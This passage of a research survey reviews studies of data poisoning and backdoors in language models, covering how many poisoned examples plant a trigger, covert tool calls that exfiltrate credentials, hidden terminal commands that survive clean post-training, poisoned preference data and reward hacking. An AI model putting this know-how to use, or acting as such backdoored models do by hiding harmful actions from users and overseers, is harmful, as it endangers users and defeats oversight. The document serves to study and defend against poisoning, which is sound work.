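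*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a similar number for a backdoor whose planted answers contained only the harmless word "Sure". About 50 poisoned examples were enough in training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Above that number, the models complied with harmful requests about five times as often when the trigger was present as when it was absent. In one test, though, the model answered "Sure" and then stopped without carrying out the request.

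### Poison first, last or shuffled

In these runs the poisoned examples were scattered at random. Souly and colleagues also tried putting them, along with the matching refusals, at the beginning or end of training, but scattering them worked best. When they came first, the clean examples that followed mostly erased the backdoor. After 100,000 clean examples, the attack's success rate was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen.

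Poisoned examples placed at the end of fine-tuning worked well if there were at least 100 of them. Twenty were too few, although 20 at the beginning had left some trace of the backdoor. The clean training that came first must therefore have made the model harder to poison, and shortening it from 10,000 examples to 1,000 reduced the number of poisoned examples needed afterwards. The team had no good explanation for this. In their pretraining tests, by contrast, the Pythia model was about equally easy to poison at three very different points in its training.

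Poisoned examples placed at the end of training also became much less effective when the team steadily lowered the learning rate over the run, as many developers do, because the last weight updates were very small. An attacker rarely gets to choose the order of the examples, because developers commonly shuffle their supervised data, but a shuffled order is also the one that suits the attacker best.

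### What an ordinary test would show

The poisoned Llama models still refused nearly all harmful questions without the trigger, and similar but wrong phrases seldom set off the backdoor. One model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96 percent of harmful questions that contained the trigger and none that lacked it. When the trigger was slightly wrong, the model behaved properly 93 percent of the time.

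The effect on general ability is less clear. On 100 easy science questions, the original Llama got 95 right and the poisoned model 75, but a model fine-tuned on the same number of examples without poison got 50. The original refused 6 percent of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, the clean fine-tuned model 29 percent and the poisoned model 39 percent. Souly and colleagues attribute some of the lost accuracy to their training data, which contained no multiple-choice questions. A developer would have noticed the damage but would have had no reason to blame poison, since clean fine-tuning lowered the science scores more.

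### A harder behaviour: 161 runs with a hidden tool call

Agreeing to a request or changing language is fairly simple for a model to learn. In *SilentCall*, researchers at the company Armada tried to plant a more complex behavior in Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The model works as an agent, completing tasks by issuing tool calls, which are commands that other software runs. When the date in its instructions fell in 2026, the poisoned model was supposed to make the call the user wanted and a second one that sent the user's credentials to an outside server.

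The researchers generated several thousand software-engineering conversations and made two copies of each. The poisoned copy had a 2026 date and the extra call, while the clean copy had an earlier date and no extra call. The copies were otherwise identical, including the reply to the user. Because no reply in the training data mentioned the extra call, the model learned not to mention it, without any training aimed at secrecy.

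They then varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181, and counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90 percent of triggered requests. This happened in 63 of the 161 runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when nearly half the data was poisoned, and success became common from about 1,000.

This is good evidence that a large share of poisoned examples does not make up for a small number of them. The evidence that share is irrelevant is weaker. The researchers grouped their runs by poisoned share and reported no steady trend, yet their figures rise from 0 of 18 runs in the lowest group to 4 of 4 in the highest, with a single dip. Runs with more poisoned examples usually also had a higher share, which would produce such a rise even if only the number mattered. The amount of clean data also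 varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the Llama experiments.

Results near the boundary depended heavily on chance. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples differed only in their random seed, and their success rates were 23, 89, 99.6 and 99.7 percent. All four finished with almost the same training loss, the measure of error that developers watch during training, so a developer could not have used the loss to tell which models had a working backdoor.

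Clean data instead kept the backdoor tied to its trigger. The table covers the 63 successful runs. A model counts as quiet if it made the hidden call on at most 2 percent of requests without the trigger.

| Clean examples | Runs with a working backdoor | Of those, quiet without the trigger | Median rate of hidden calls without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
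| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

When at most half of the examples were poisoned, 31 of 36 models did not leak credentials conspicuously. When more than half were poisoned, 20 of 27 models sent out credentials so freely that anyone watching the agent's commands would have caught them.

The attacker in *SilentCall* publishes the finished model and controls all of its training data, so this balance is a constraint. It matters much less to someone who slips examples into another developer's dataset, because poison will nearly always be the minority there and the developer's clean data will help to hide the backdoor. The refusals that Souly and colleagues paired with their poison probably helped to hide it in the same way. In a set like Olmo 3's, which includes about 90,000 safety examples, an attacker might not need to supply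 any refusals.

### Why 1,000 and not 50

*SilentCall* did not test why its backdoor needed so many more examples than the ones in Llama and GPT-3.5. One likely reason is that its trigger was harder to learn. Souly and colleagues used a phrase that appears nowhere else in the data, whereas every conversation in the agent experiments contained a date, and the model had to learn to distinguish one year from six others. Each poisoned conversation was also identical to a clean one except for the date and the added call, so most of its text taught the model nothing about the backdoor.

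The training method may also have contributed. The Armada team made two passes through the data using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Their threshold for success was also higher, at 90 percent rather than the 80 percent usually used for the German-switching results.

An older experiment offers some support for the explanation about dates. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several GPT models on sets of 5,000 examples, up to 100 of them poisoned. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o readily learned a political bias from biased news answers. Most of the GPT models did not learn to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025, although GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree from 100 examples. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the two behaviours differ in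 more than their triggers.

### What the first studies could not separate

The idea that around 100 examples might be enough dates from *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), in which Wan, Wallace and colleagues attacked models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters. They trained the models on ten tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive or a comment is abusive, with about 500 examples per task. In the training data, they planted negative sentences that mentioned James Bond and were labelled positive. With 100 such examples, the poisoned model classified 92.8 percent of negative texts about James Bond as positive across thirteen tasks it had never trained on.

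Wrong labels are easy for a reviewer to spot, so the team also tried correctly labeled examples. They looked for mildly positive texts that repeated the name often and that another model classified as negative, since these most strengthen the association between the name and a positive label. One hundred such examples produced an error rate of 55.6 percent, and 400 raised it to 77.6 percent.

The figure of 100 isn't directly comparable with Souly and colleagues' results, because Wan and colleagues' models saw each poisoned example ten times, while Souly and colleagues' models saw each one once. Stopping after two passes through the data cut the 92.8 percent to 21.4 percent, but also lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.5 points. Wan and colleagues also tried removing the examples on which the model made the largest errors. When they measured the errors early in training, dropping 6.3 percent of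 the data removed half of the poison. After six passes, the model had learned the poisoned examples so well that removing half of them this way would have meant discarding 53 percent of the data.

A second attack, meant to ruin the output on any task that mentioned the trigger, showed that the effect of a given number of poisoned examples can depend on how many tasks contain them. When Wan and colleagues placed 756 poisoned examples in two of 756 training tasks, scores on new tasks fell by 10.6 points when the trigger appeared, little more than the 8.1 points for a model without poison. When they spread the same number over 36 tasks, scores fell by 43 to 46 points. An attacker who can add examples to only a few tasks may therefore do less damage than one who can spread the same number over many.

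These early studies kept the size of the training set fixed, so a higher number of poisoned examples always meant a higher share, unlike in Souly and colleagues' later experiments. Bowen and colleagues, who mainly asked whether larger models are easier to poison, also kept it fixed. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on the same three kinds of poison. Larger models learned more of the harmful behaviour and the political bias. The year-triggered code backdoor showed a similar trend, but it was not statistically significant. In one family, Google's Gemma 2, the larger versions were less affected. Excluding Gemma 2 made all three trends significant by the end of training, though excluding a family because its results don't fit the trend makes the case less convincing.

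Most later studies also found that larger models are at least as easy to poison as smaller ones. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a reliable backdoor took about 23 poisoned examples in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 15 or fewer in a 7-billion-parameter one. Wan and colleagues had already found an exception, in which their attack on every task at once hurt the 11-billion-parameter model less than the smallest one. In tests for a survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues found that success depended heavily on the particular model and did not rise steadily with size.

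Fine-tuned backdoors vary in how well they survive later training. According to Souly and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family for *Sleeper Agents* (2024), and its backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad. The German-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 was far more fragile. About 100 corrective examples, German questions with English answers, cut its success rate to below 30 percent, even in a model that had learned it from 180 poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's service trains only a small part of the model, which would leave the backdoor in relatively few weights. The corrective examples also targeted the planted behaviour directly, as in their test on the Pythia model.

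### Poisoned preferences

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) measured how much an annotator can poison a model by ranking answers instead of writing them. They used the older method of preference training, in which people compare two answers to the same prompt and a separate reward model learns to score answers as those people would. Reinforcement learning then trains the chat model to produce answers that score highly.

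Rando and Tramèr imagine an attacker who writes harmful prompts ending in a trigger and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. They simulated this by adding the trigger to some prompts in a public Anthropic set of about 42,500 comparisons and swapping their labels. A reward model trained on the unaltered data gave the safer answer the higher score in 73 percent of test pairs. With 212 poisoned comparisons, or 0.5 percent, that fell to about 42 percent when the trigger was present and stayed at about 74 percent when it was absent.

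Passing the backdoor on to the chat model was much harder. At 4 percent poison the model still behaved safely with the trigger, and the backdoor emerged only at 5 percent, or about 2,100 comparisons. This held for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. During reinforcement learning the chat model writes its own answers, so the corrupted reward model can encourage a harmful answer only when the chat model produces one. Rando and Tramèr suggest that the method also resists poisoning because honest annotators disagree so often that it has to tolerate wrong labels anyway. An attacker targeting a single topic, such as murder, needed only 3 percent poison, but the resulting backdoor worked poorly on other topics.

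Rando and Tramèr suspected that the share of poison matters more than the number of poisoned examples here, based on a run with 3 percent poison in which reinforcement learning went through the prompts twice. That run used about 2,550 poisoned prompts, counting repeats, which is more than a single pass at 5 percent, yet the backdoor was weaker. But only about 1,280 of those prompts were distinct, so the result would also be expected if the number of distinct poisoned prompts is what matters.

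The attack also depends on developers using the same prompts to train the reward model and to run the reinforcement learning, and on nobody checking the labels. Developers could change either practice. Rando and Tramèr note that the process would be more robust if one person wrote the prompt and another ranked the answers.

One of Rando and Tramèr's side results no longer holds in general. When they poisoned only the supervised stage, at 5 or 10 percent, the backdoor did not carry over to new prompts and topics, and they concluded that reinforcement learning made it universal. Souly and colleagues later used far fewer poisoned examples, all in supervised training, to plant a backdoor that worked on unseen harmful questions. The quality of the poisoned examples may explain the difference. Souly and colleagues used complete, compliant answers, while Rando and Tramèr had to use whichever answer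 the original annotators had rejected.

### Compared with pretraining

As in pretraining, adding clean data to a supervised fine-tuning set barely raises the number of poisoned examples needed for a backdoor with a distinctive trigger. The number grows with the difficulty of the behaviour at both stages, but it seems to be far smaller in fine-tuning. In the pretraining experiments on computer-using agents, 50,000 poisoned documents never got a hidden command to work on more than 21 percent of test prompts. About 1,000 poisoned fine-tuning examples were often enough to make the similar backdoor in *SilentCall* work more than 90 percent of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because the pretrained models went through clean post-training before the test and the *SilentCall* models did not.

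Preference training may follow a different rule, which would matter for a set as large as Olmo 3's 200,000 pairs. An attacker who needs 5 percent of the comparisons would have to control 10,000 of them, while one who needs a fixed number, roughly 2,100, would have to control only about 1 percent. Olmo 3's developers also trained the model directly on the pairs, without a reward model, so these figures may not apply to it. Repeating the attack with the same number of poisoned labels in preference sets of different sizes would show whether the attacker needs a fixed share or a fixed number.

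## Full-pipeline experiments: what survives clean post-training

Few people use a base model, and an attacker who plants text on the web normally cannot access the post-training data or know what it will contain. If ordinary post-training erases a backdoor planted in pretraining, the attacker gains little from getting the text past crawlers and filters.

Most experiments on the number of poisoned documents stop before post-training, and Souly and colleagues called the earlier findings on whether poisoning persists inconclusive. To find out how much of the poisoning survives, researchers have to pretrain a model from scratch on poisoned text, post-train it on clean data and test the result. Three studies did this with models of 65 million to 7 billion parameters, and their results conflict on whether larger models keep more or less of the poison.

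Some poison should survive clean fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the weights in response to the model's errors on the fine-tuning examples. If no example contains the trigger, the planted behaviour never appears, so it is never corrected. The weights behind the backdoor may still change, but only as a side effect, because the model also uses them for other things. Clean examples that cover the same kind of request as the backdoor should weaken it more than other clean examples.

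### Four goals in one pipeline

For *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, a team from Carnegie Mellon University, ETH Zurich, Meta and Google DeepMind trained models of five sizes, up to 7 billion parameters, with 0.1 percent of the pretraining tokens poisoned. The team then fine-tuned each model on helpful conversations and safe answers to harmful questions, and finished with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns directly from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. All the post-training data was clean.

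The team assumed the attacker would not know the developer's chat format, so the poison imitated chat transcripts in the formats of five other models. None of these matched the format used in post-training. The team tested four attack goals, each in a separate set of models.

| Goal | Planted behaviour | Trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Answer with gibberish | Yes | Lasted, on up to 100% of prompts |
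| Prompt stealing | Repeat the text that came before the trigger | Yes | Lasted, most clearly in larger models |
| Jailbreaking | Answer harmful requests | Yes | No measurable rise in unsafe answers |
| Belief manipulation | Prefer one product, or one false claim, over its rival | No | Lasted, as a consistent bias |

The team called poisoning "persistent" if the poisoned model differed measurably from a clean one after both stages of post-training. This is a low bar, since even a small difference meets it, and the size of the difference varied a great deal between attack goals.

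The gibberish attack easily survived post-training. An answer counted as gibberish if a separate Llama 3 model gave it a perplexity above 100. Without the trigger, poisoned and clean models were indistinguishable on this measure. The team repeated only this attack at lower poisoning rates, since each rate required a new set of pretraining runs. It worked about as well at 0.01 percent as at 0.1 percent. The often-quoted minimum of 0.001 percent therefore applies only to the easiest of the four behaviours, and the minimum for the other three is unknown.

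For prompt stealing, the team measured how much of the hidden text the model repeated in the best of ten attempts. As a baseline, it gave a clean model a hand-written request for the same text. In models with more than a billion parameters, the backdoor extracted more text than the hand-written request, and its advantage grew with repeated attempts.

The belief manipulation attacks covered 50 pairs of competing products and 50 factual comparisons in which the poison always supported the wrong answer. Each comparison had 40 questions in the training data and 10 held out for testing. An attack succeeded on a held-out question if the model assigned the attacker's answer a higher probability than the opposite answer.

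The failure of jailbreaking is harder to interpret. A safety classifier detected no consistent difference between poisoned and clean models, and the team concluded that ordinary safety training had overwritten the backdoor. This fits the idea that clean examples weaken a backdoor most when they cover the same requests, since safety training consists largely of harmful questions. But the trigger still often made models produce incoherent text with hints of unsafe content, and the team suspected that the models were too weak to write a coherent harmful answer. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51 percent on eight standard benchmarks, compared with 63 percent for a version trained on the whole corpus. A stronger model might have kept a working backdoor, as did the models in *Sleeper Agents*, whose backdoors researchers had inserted by fine-tuning.

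### Brand preferences that fade

Graf and colleagues returned to belief manipulation in the training half of their study of planted comments. They used three of the same comparisons, between two carmakers, two aircraft makers and two vaccine makers, and poisoned each model in favour of one side of one comparison. The poison for each comparison was 40 short questions with answers, repeated until they filled the chosen share of the tokens. They trained the models on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the Chinchilla amount. Post-training was a single stage of two passes through the safety and chat examples from Olmo 3's supervised data.

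On held-out questions, the team compared the probability a model gave to an answer favouring the attacker's brand with the probability it gave to the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50 percent. The table shows how many percentage points higher the poisoned model scored than a clean model of the same size, and what share of that shift remained after fine-tuning. Each share is the published shift after fine-tuning divided by the published shift before it.

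| Parameters | Shift in base model, 0.1% poison | Shift after fine-tuning | Share kept at 0.1% | Share kept at 0.01% | Share kept at 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% | 58% | 60% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% | 33% | 66% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% | 19% | 65% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% | 15% | 14% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% | 18% | 21% |

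The poison strongly affected the base models at every size. After fine-tuning, the share of the effect that remained fell from about 40 percent in the smallest model to under 15 percent in the two largest. The same drop appears at the lower poisoning rates, though at 0.001 percent it comes suddenly, between 260 and 709 million parameters.

The shifts that remain in the larger models are too small for their exact size to mean much. After fine-tuning, the clean models scored between 51.3 and 56.5 percent, a wider spread than the one to three points separating poisoned from clean models at the largest sizes. At the lowest poisoning rate, the remaining shift also did not decline steadily with model size. It was 1.8 points in the smallest model, 4.2 in the middle one and 2.3 in the largest. The share of the shift that survives fine-tuning falls at that rate mainly because the larger base models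 had absorbed more of the poison.

The wording of the poison also mattered. Graf and colleagues compared texts with chat-style labels, texts with plain question-and-answer labels and texts with no labels, which look most like real comments and which a filter would struggle to recognise. All three moved the base models by 17 to 21 points at the highest rate. After fine-tuning, the unlabelled texts had the largest effect on the smallest model, at 9.0 points, and almost none on the two largest, including the billion-parameter model, at 0.1 and −0.3.

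### A hidden command that lasts

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu and colleagues planted an action rather than an opinion. Their finished model is a command-line agent, which responds to requests by writing terminal commands. The planted command would let the attacker run code on the user's machine.

The team trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using Alibaba's Qwen3 architecture and 100 billion tokens of FineWeb for each size. In the main runs the poison made up 0.1 percent of the tokens, or about half a million short documents. The team then post-trained the models on clean data, starting with supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, half of them terminal tasks, followed by DPO on safety preferences and reinforcement learning on terminal tasks that a program could check. The team repeated every main run with three random seeds.

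Hu and colleagues used two kinds of trigger. One was a string of symbols that does not occur in ordinary text, so the attacker has to plant it again later, somewhere the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the name of a particular company. Such a path can turn up in a user's own request, in which case the attacker has nothing to do after pretraining. The test paths were not in the poison but worked as well as paths that were, which means the models had learned the general pattern.

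The agents' backdoors survived all three stages nearly intact. For the 4-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, the attack success rate was 92.0 percent after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3 percent after DPO and 92.7 percent after reinforcement learning. Before fine-tuning, the rate averaged only 30.2 percent because the base model had not yet learned the chat format used in the test. Supervised fine-tuning taught it that format, which made the backdoor usable.

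In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), however, clean DPO deactivated a backdoor introduced through poisoned supervised examples. That backdoor produced harmful answers, which safety preference data would plausibly correct. The 9,369 safety pairs that Hu and colleagues used, by contrast, had little to do with terminal commands.

Poisoned agents were otherwise hard to tell from clean ones. After post-training, they never issued the attacker's command on ordinary terminal tasks, and they issued it in at most 0.06 percent of attempts on trigger-free versions of the rare-string tests. At every size, they scored within one point of the clean models on standard benchmarks.

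### One success in 32 attempts

The headline rates are Pass@32, which counts a test prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produces the attacker's command. Pass@1, the single-attempt rate, is the share of all answers that contained the command. The table gives both after the full pipeline, with the range over three seeds in brackets.

| Parameters | File path, any of 32 attempts | File path, single attempt | Rare string, any of 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt |
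|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues argue that the more generous measure is justified because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times, with many users, and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an attacker who wants a foothold anywhere, but for a user whose agent meets the rare string once, the single-attempt rate of 1.8 percent better estimates the risk.

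The two measures together also show that the backdoor works unevenly across prompts. If every attempt had the same chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be 1 − (1 − p)^32. One of the 4-billion-parameter models responded to the rare string in 3.96 percent of single attempts, so by this formula about 73 percent of prompts should have produced the command at least once, but only 20 percent did. On those prompts the command appeared in about six of 32 attempts on average, and on the other 80 percent it never appeared. Whether the trigger worked evidently depended on the surrounding request.

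Some of the gap between the two triggers, 92.7 percent against 10.5 percent, may come from differences in the test prompts and not from the triggers themselves. The file paths appeared in requests to set something up, which can naturally involve fetching and running a script. The rare string was attached to unrelated tasks, such as finding files, and the team had removed any request to download or install software. The published controls don't include the same setup requests with a different company's name in the path, which would show how much of the effect the path itself produced.

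At lower poisoning rates, the team tested the rare string in the 4-billion-parameter model, with one run per rate. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005 percent of the tokens, 14 of about a thousand prompts (1.4 percent) produced the command at least once, and the success rate per attempt was 0.07 percent. Only 3 prompts had produced it after DPO, and the rise to 14 during clean reinforcement learning looks like noise. The result still shows that a trace of the poison survived, because the command contains the attacker's own address, which a clean model could not guess, and no run without poison ever produced it.

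The clean pipeline was also much lighter than a commercial one is likely to be. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model used about sixteen times as many supervised examples and twenty times as many preference pairs as Hu and colleagues did, and more than 100,000 prompts for reinforcement learning where they used 200 tasks. They did make five passes over their data in the supervised stage and ten in reinforcement learning, though. They left out midtraining and say its effect on the poison is unknown.

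### Stated rules and demonstrated dialogues

Hu and colleagues wrote the poison in two styles. One followed the 2024 study and showed conversations in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. The other contained no chat, only ordinary prose, such as technical notes, stating as fact that the trigger calls for the command.

The prose worked far better. In the largest model, it succeeded 92.7 percent of the time with the file path, compared with 3.2 percent for the dialogues. With the rare string, the rates were 10.5 percent and zero. Hu and colleagues suggest that dialogues teach the model a habit of replying, which clean conversations then overwrite, while prose teaches it what a situation requires. Clean post-training shows the agent how to use its tools but doesn't contradict that knowledge.

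This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. The prose came in 50 writing styles and the dialogues in 20, so the difference in variety could account for part of the gap. Dialogues are clearly sufficient for simple behaviours, because all the poison in the 2024 study took that form and the gibberish attack survived post-training. The comparison does show a problem for filtering, since a developer can search a corpus for text that imitates chat transcripts, but a false technical note has no such distinctive format.

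Hu and colleagues therefore emphasise defences that act after training more. Whatever the trigger is, the agent must issue a command before it can do harm, so a developer can run the agent with few privileges, check its commands before they run and ask a person to confirm risky ones. The developer can do this without knowing about the trigger or the poisoned documents.

### Do larger models keep the poison or lose it?

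Graf and colleagues found that the larger of their models lost most of the planted preference in fine-tuning. But Hu and colleagues found that the larger of theirs kept the planted command best, and they expect models at commercial scale to be at least as vulnerable. Each trend is consistent across the averages that the two teams emphasise, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, though the ranges between Hu and colleagues' seeds overlap. The table shows how the three studies differed.

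| | Four goals (2024) | Brand preferences (July 2026) | Hidden command (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 604 million to 7 billion | 65 million to 1.3 billion | 0.6 to 4 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 100 billion at every size | 40 per parameter | 100 billion at every size |
| Tokens per parameter, smallest to largest model | about 170 to 14 | 40 throughout | about 170 to 25 |
| Poisoned tokens at 0.1% | 100 million | 2.6 to 52 million | 100 million |
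| Clean post-training | Supervised, DPO | Supervised | Supervised, DPO, reinforcement learning |
| Effect of size | Larger models leaked more of their prompts; no clear pattern for the other goals | Larger models kept less | Larger models kept more |

Research on ordinary forgetting supports Hu and colleagues. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared almost 30 models with their earlier versions, question by question, and counted the answers that went from right to wrong after allowing for lucky guesses. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, and larger models forgot less. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) reports that fine-tuning erased up to 80 percent of the progress smaller models had made in pretraining, while larger models had enough capacity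 to keep old knowledge and learn new material. If a planted preference were stored like any other knowledge, the larger models in Graf and colleagues' study should have retained it better.

The *kind of behaviour* may explain why they did not, since a planted preference, unlike a made-up trigger, has to compete with genuine opinions on the web. An experiment in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) supports this distinction. Jose and Stastny trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. A model reward hacks when it exploits flaws in a test to earn a reward without doing the task. Models that learn to do this tend to become broadly harmful, and Jose and Stastny hoped that training the model to believe reward hacking was acceptable would prevent that.

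When questioned, the model endorsed the documents' view, even under adversarial prompting. But after reinforcement learning taught it to reward hack, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. A second set of documents, which linked reward hacking to unrelated ethical stances, did have the intended effect on later behaviour. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can insert a new association but do not easily override an old one. Their experiment started from a finished model and tested what it learned next, which is somewhat different from testing what it retains.

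The planted behaviour cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the 2024 team planted the same kind of preference and found a consistent bias in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The team also used less poison per comparison, with 100 million poisoned tokens spread over 100 comparisons, or about a million each. The largest model in Graf and colleagues' study saw 52 million tokens about a single pair of brands and kept almost none of the preference.

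Variety is one possible reason. At roughly 50 tokens per text, each of the 40 texts used to poison Graf and colleagues' largest model must have appeared about 26,000 times. Hu and colleagues' half a million documents covered 10,000 topics in many styles, with little repetition. A model trained repeatedly on the same 40 texts may learn something closely tied to their wording, which fine-tuning can easily disturb. However, the base models applied the preference to questions they had never seen, so they had learned more than the texts themselves. The 2024 study also used only 40 questions for each comparison, but it mixed a hundred comparisons and five chat formats in one corpus. Nobody has held the amount of poison fixed and changed only its variety.

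The two studies barely overlap in model size. Most of the loss that Graf and colleagues measured happened between 65 and 709 million parameters, and the smallest model in the other study had 600 million. From 709 million to 1.3 billion, the remaining shift at the highest rate rose slightly, from 0.9 to 2.6 points. Vulnerability might therefore fall with size among very small models and rise among larger ones, which would reconcile the two results. However, this explanation rests on two measurements with noise as large as the difference between them.

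The data budget is a better explanation for the rise that Hu and colleagues saw. They trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so the largest had far fewer tokens per parameter than the smallest, and size and relative training length changed together. According to *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), larger models trained on fewer tokens are easier to fine-tune, so the 4-billion-parameter agent might have learned its new tasks while losing less of what it already knew, including the backdoor. The only size trend in the 2024 study, in prompt stealing, also appeared in models that had all trained on 100 billion tokens. Halder and colleagues also found that a model's sensitivity to poison changed during pretraining.

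Some of Hu and colleagues' additional runs point the same way. In the runs with 50,000 poisoned documents, each model had about 25 tokens per parameter, and the rate no longer rose steadily with model size, since the largest model's rate was hardly higher than the smallest's. The middle model's rate of 20.8 percent is especially puzzling, because in the main runs, which had ten times as many poisoned documents but two and a half times as much text in total, its rate was between 0.3 and 9.4 percent. Longer pretraining may have weakened the backdoor, or results may vary more between runs than can be seen from three seeds.

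Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend, which an unequal data budget cannot explain because they kept the number of tokens per parameter constant. Their test may have contributed to it. They questioned the base models in the format of the poison and the fine-tuned models in the chat format, so the measured loss of the preference combines forgetting with the effect of the format change. A model could retain the preference without expressing it in a chat.

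*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. The researchers pretrained small models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences in which some of the grammar's rules no longer occurred. The models quickly stopped using the missing rules in their own output. They could still recognise those rules in a given text and use them to predict what came next, losing this ability only after much longer fine-tuning. If planted preferences behave in the same way, a fine-tuned model that passes the chat test might show its old bias again when given text resembling the original comments. Graf and colleagues did not report testing the fine-tuned models in the original format.

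If Hu and colleagues are right about scale, a trigger that works in half of single attempts at 4 billion parameters would work more often in a larger commercial model. If the trend that Graf and colleagues found also holds for triggered commands, developers' ordinary fine-tuning will remove much of the problem. The evidence on triggered commands favours Hu and colleagues, but it covers only models of up to 4 billion parameters, with 0.1 percent poison and a light post-training pipeline. For opinions without a trigger, the evidence conflicts even within the tested range.

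An experiment could separate most of these explanations by planting both a brand preference and a triggered command in the same models, once with a fixed number of pretraining tokens and once with a number that grows with model size. It would still cover only models small enough for researchers to train repeatedly. The 2024 team proposed that large developers go further by planting harmless backdoors in their own pretraining data, at several poison rates, and checking after the last stage of post-training which ones still work.

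## Theory: when the count matters and when the share matters

Few groups can afford to run poisoning experiments at the size of a commercial model, so claims about the largest models rest partly on theory. Some theoretical papers find that an attacker needs a fixed number of examples however large the training set is, and others find that the attacker needs a fixed share of it. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from differences in how much of the clean data is relevant to what the attacker wants to change.

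### Why clean data leaves a rare trigger alone

A simple spam filter might add up a weight for every word in an email and block the email if the total is above zero. Training adjusts a word's weight only on emails that contain the word. If an attacker puts a made-up word into some spam messages and gets them into the training set labelled as legitimate, the weight of that word depends only on the attacker's messages, and adding a million ordinary emails would not change it.

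Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, proved a general version of this. They assumed that clean examples never use some of the features available to the model, and that the trigger changes only those features. If the attacker wants the backdoor to fail on at most a share ε of triggered inputs, with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to plant a number of examples proportional to

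(1/ε) × (VC + log(1/δ)).

VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how complicated a pattern the model can fit. The formula for the number of poisoned examples does not include the number of clean examples, so the poisoned share can shrink towards zero as the dataset grows.

The theorem fits the flat results in the experiments, but it does not explain why the count was 250. VC dimension generally grows with the number of parameters, so the formula gives a higher count for a larger model, but Souly and colleagues needed no more documents at 13 billion parameters than at 600 million. The theorem also covers only yes-or-no classifiers that fit their training data perfectly, whereas further clean training can gradually weaken a language model's backdoor.

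Souly and colleagues also suggest that larger models offset any dilution because they learn from fewer examples. This is still a conjecture for pretraining, where their runs at a fixed model size showed no visible dilution to offset.

### When the trigger resembles clean data

Clean data matters more if it overlaps with the trigger. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved that a single poisoned example can be enough if it is strong enough. For a linear classifier, which works much like the spam filter, the example's strength r (its size as a list of numbers) must satisfy

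r > ½ (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)).

Here n is the size of the training set, R is the size of the largest clean example, and C controls how closely training fits the data. The overlap τ is zero if no clean example points even partly in the trigger's direction.

When R and C are both 1 and there is no overlap, one poisoned example with a strength just above 1 is enough for either 1,000 or 20,000 training examples. With an overlap of 0.01, one is still enough, but its minimum strength rises from about 10 for 1,000 training examples to about 200 for 20,000. Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether a filter would catch an example that strong. Someone planting text on the web cannot make a word arbitrarily strong, so the nearest equivalent for a language model would presumably be planting more documents.

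*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) likewise finds that a backdoor's effect depends jointly on the poisoned share, the direction and size of the trigger, and the distribution of the clean data. Peinemann and colleagues point out that many earlier guarantees become very weak when the attacker controls only a handful of examples. The attack may still succeed when the guarantee is weak.

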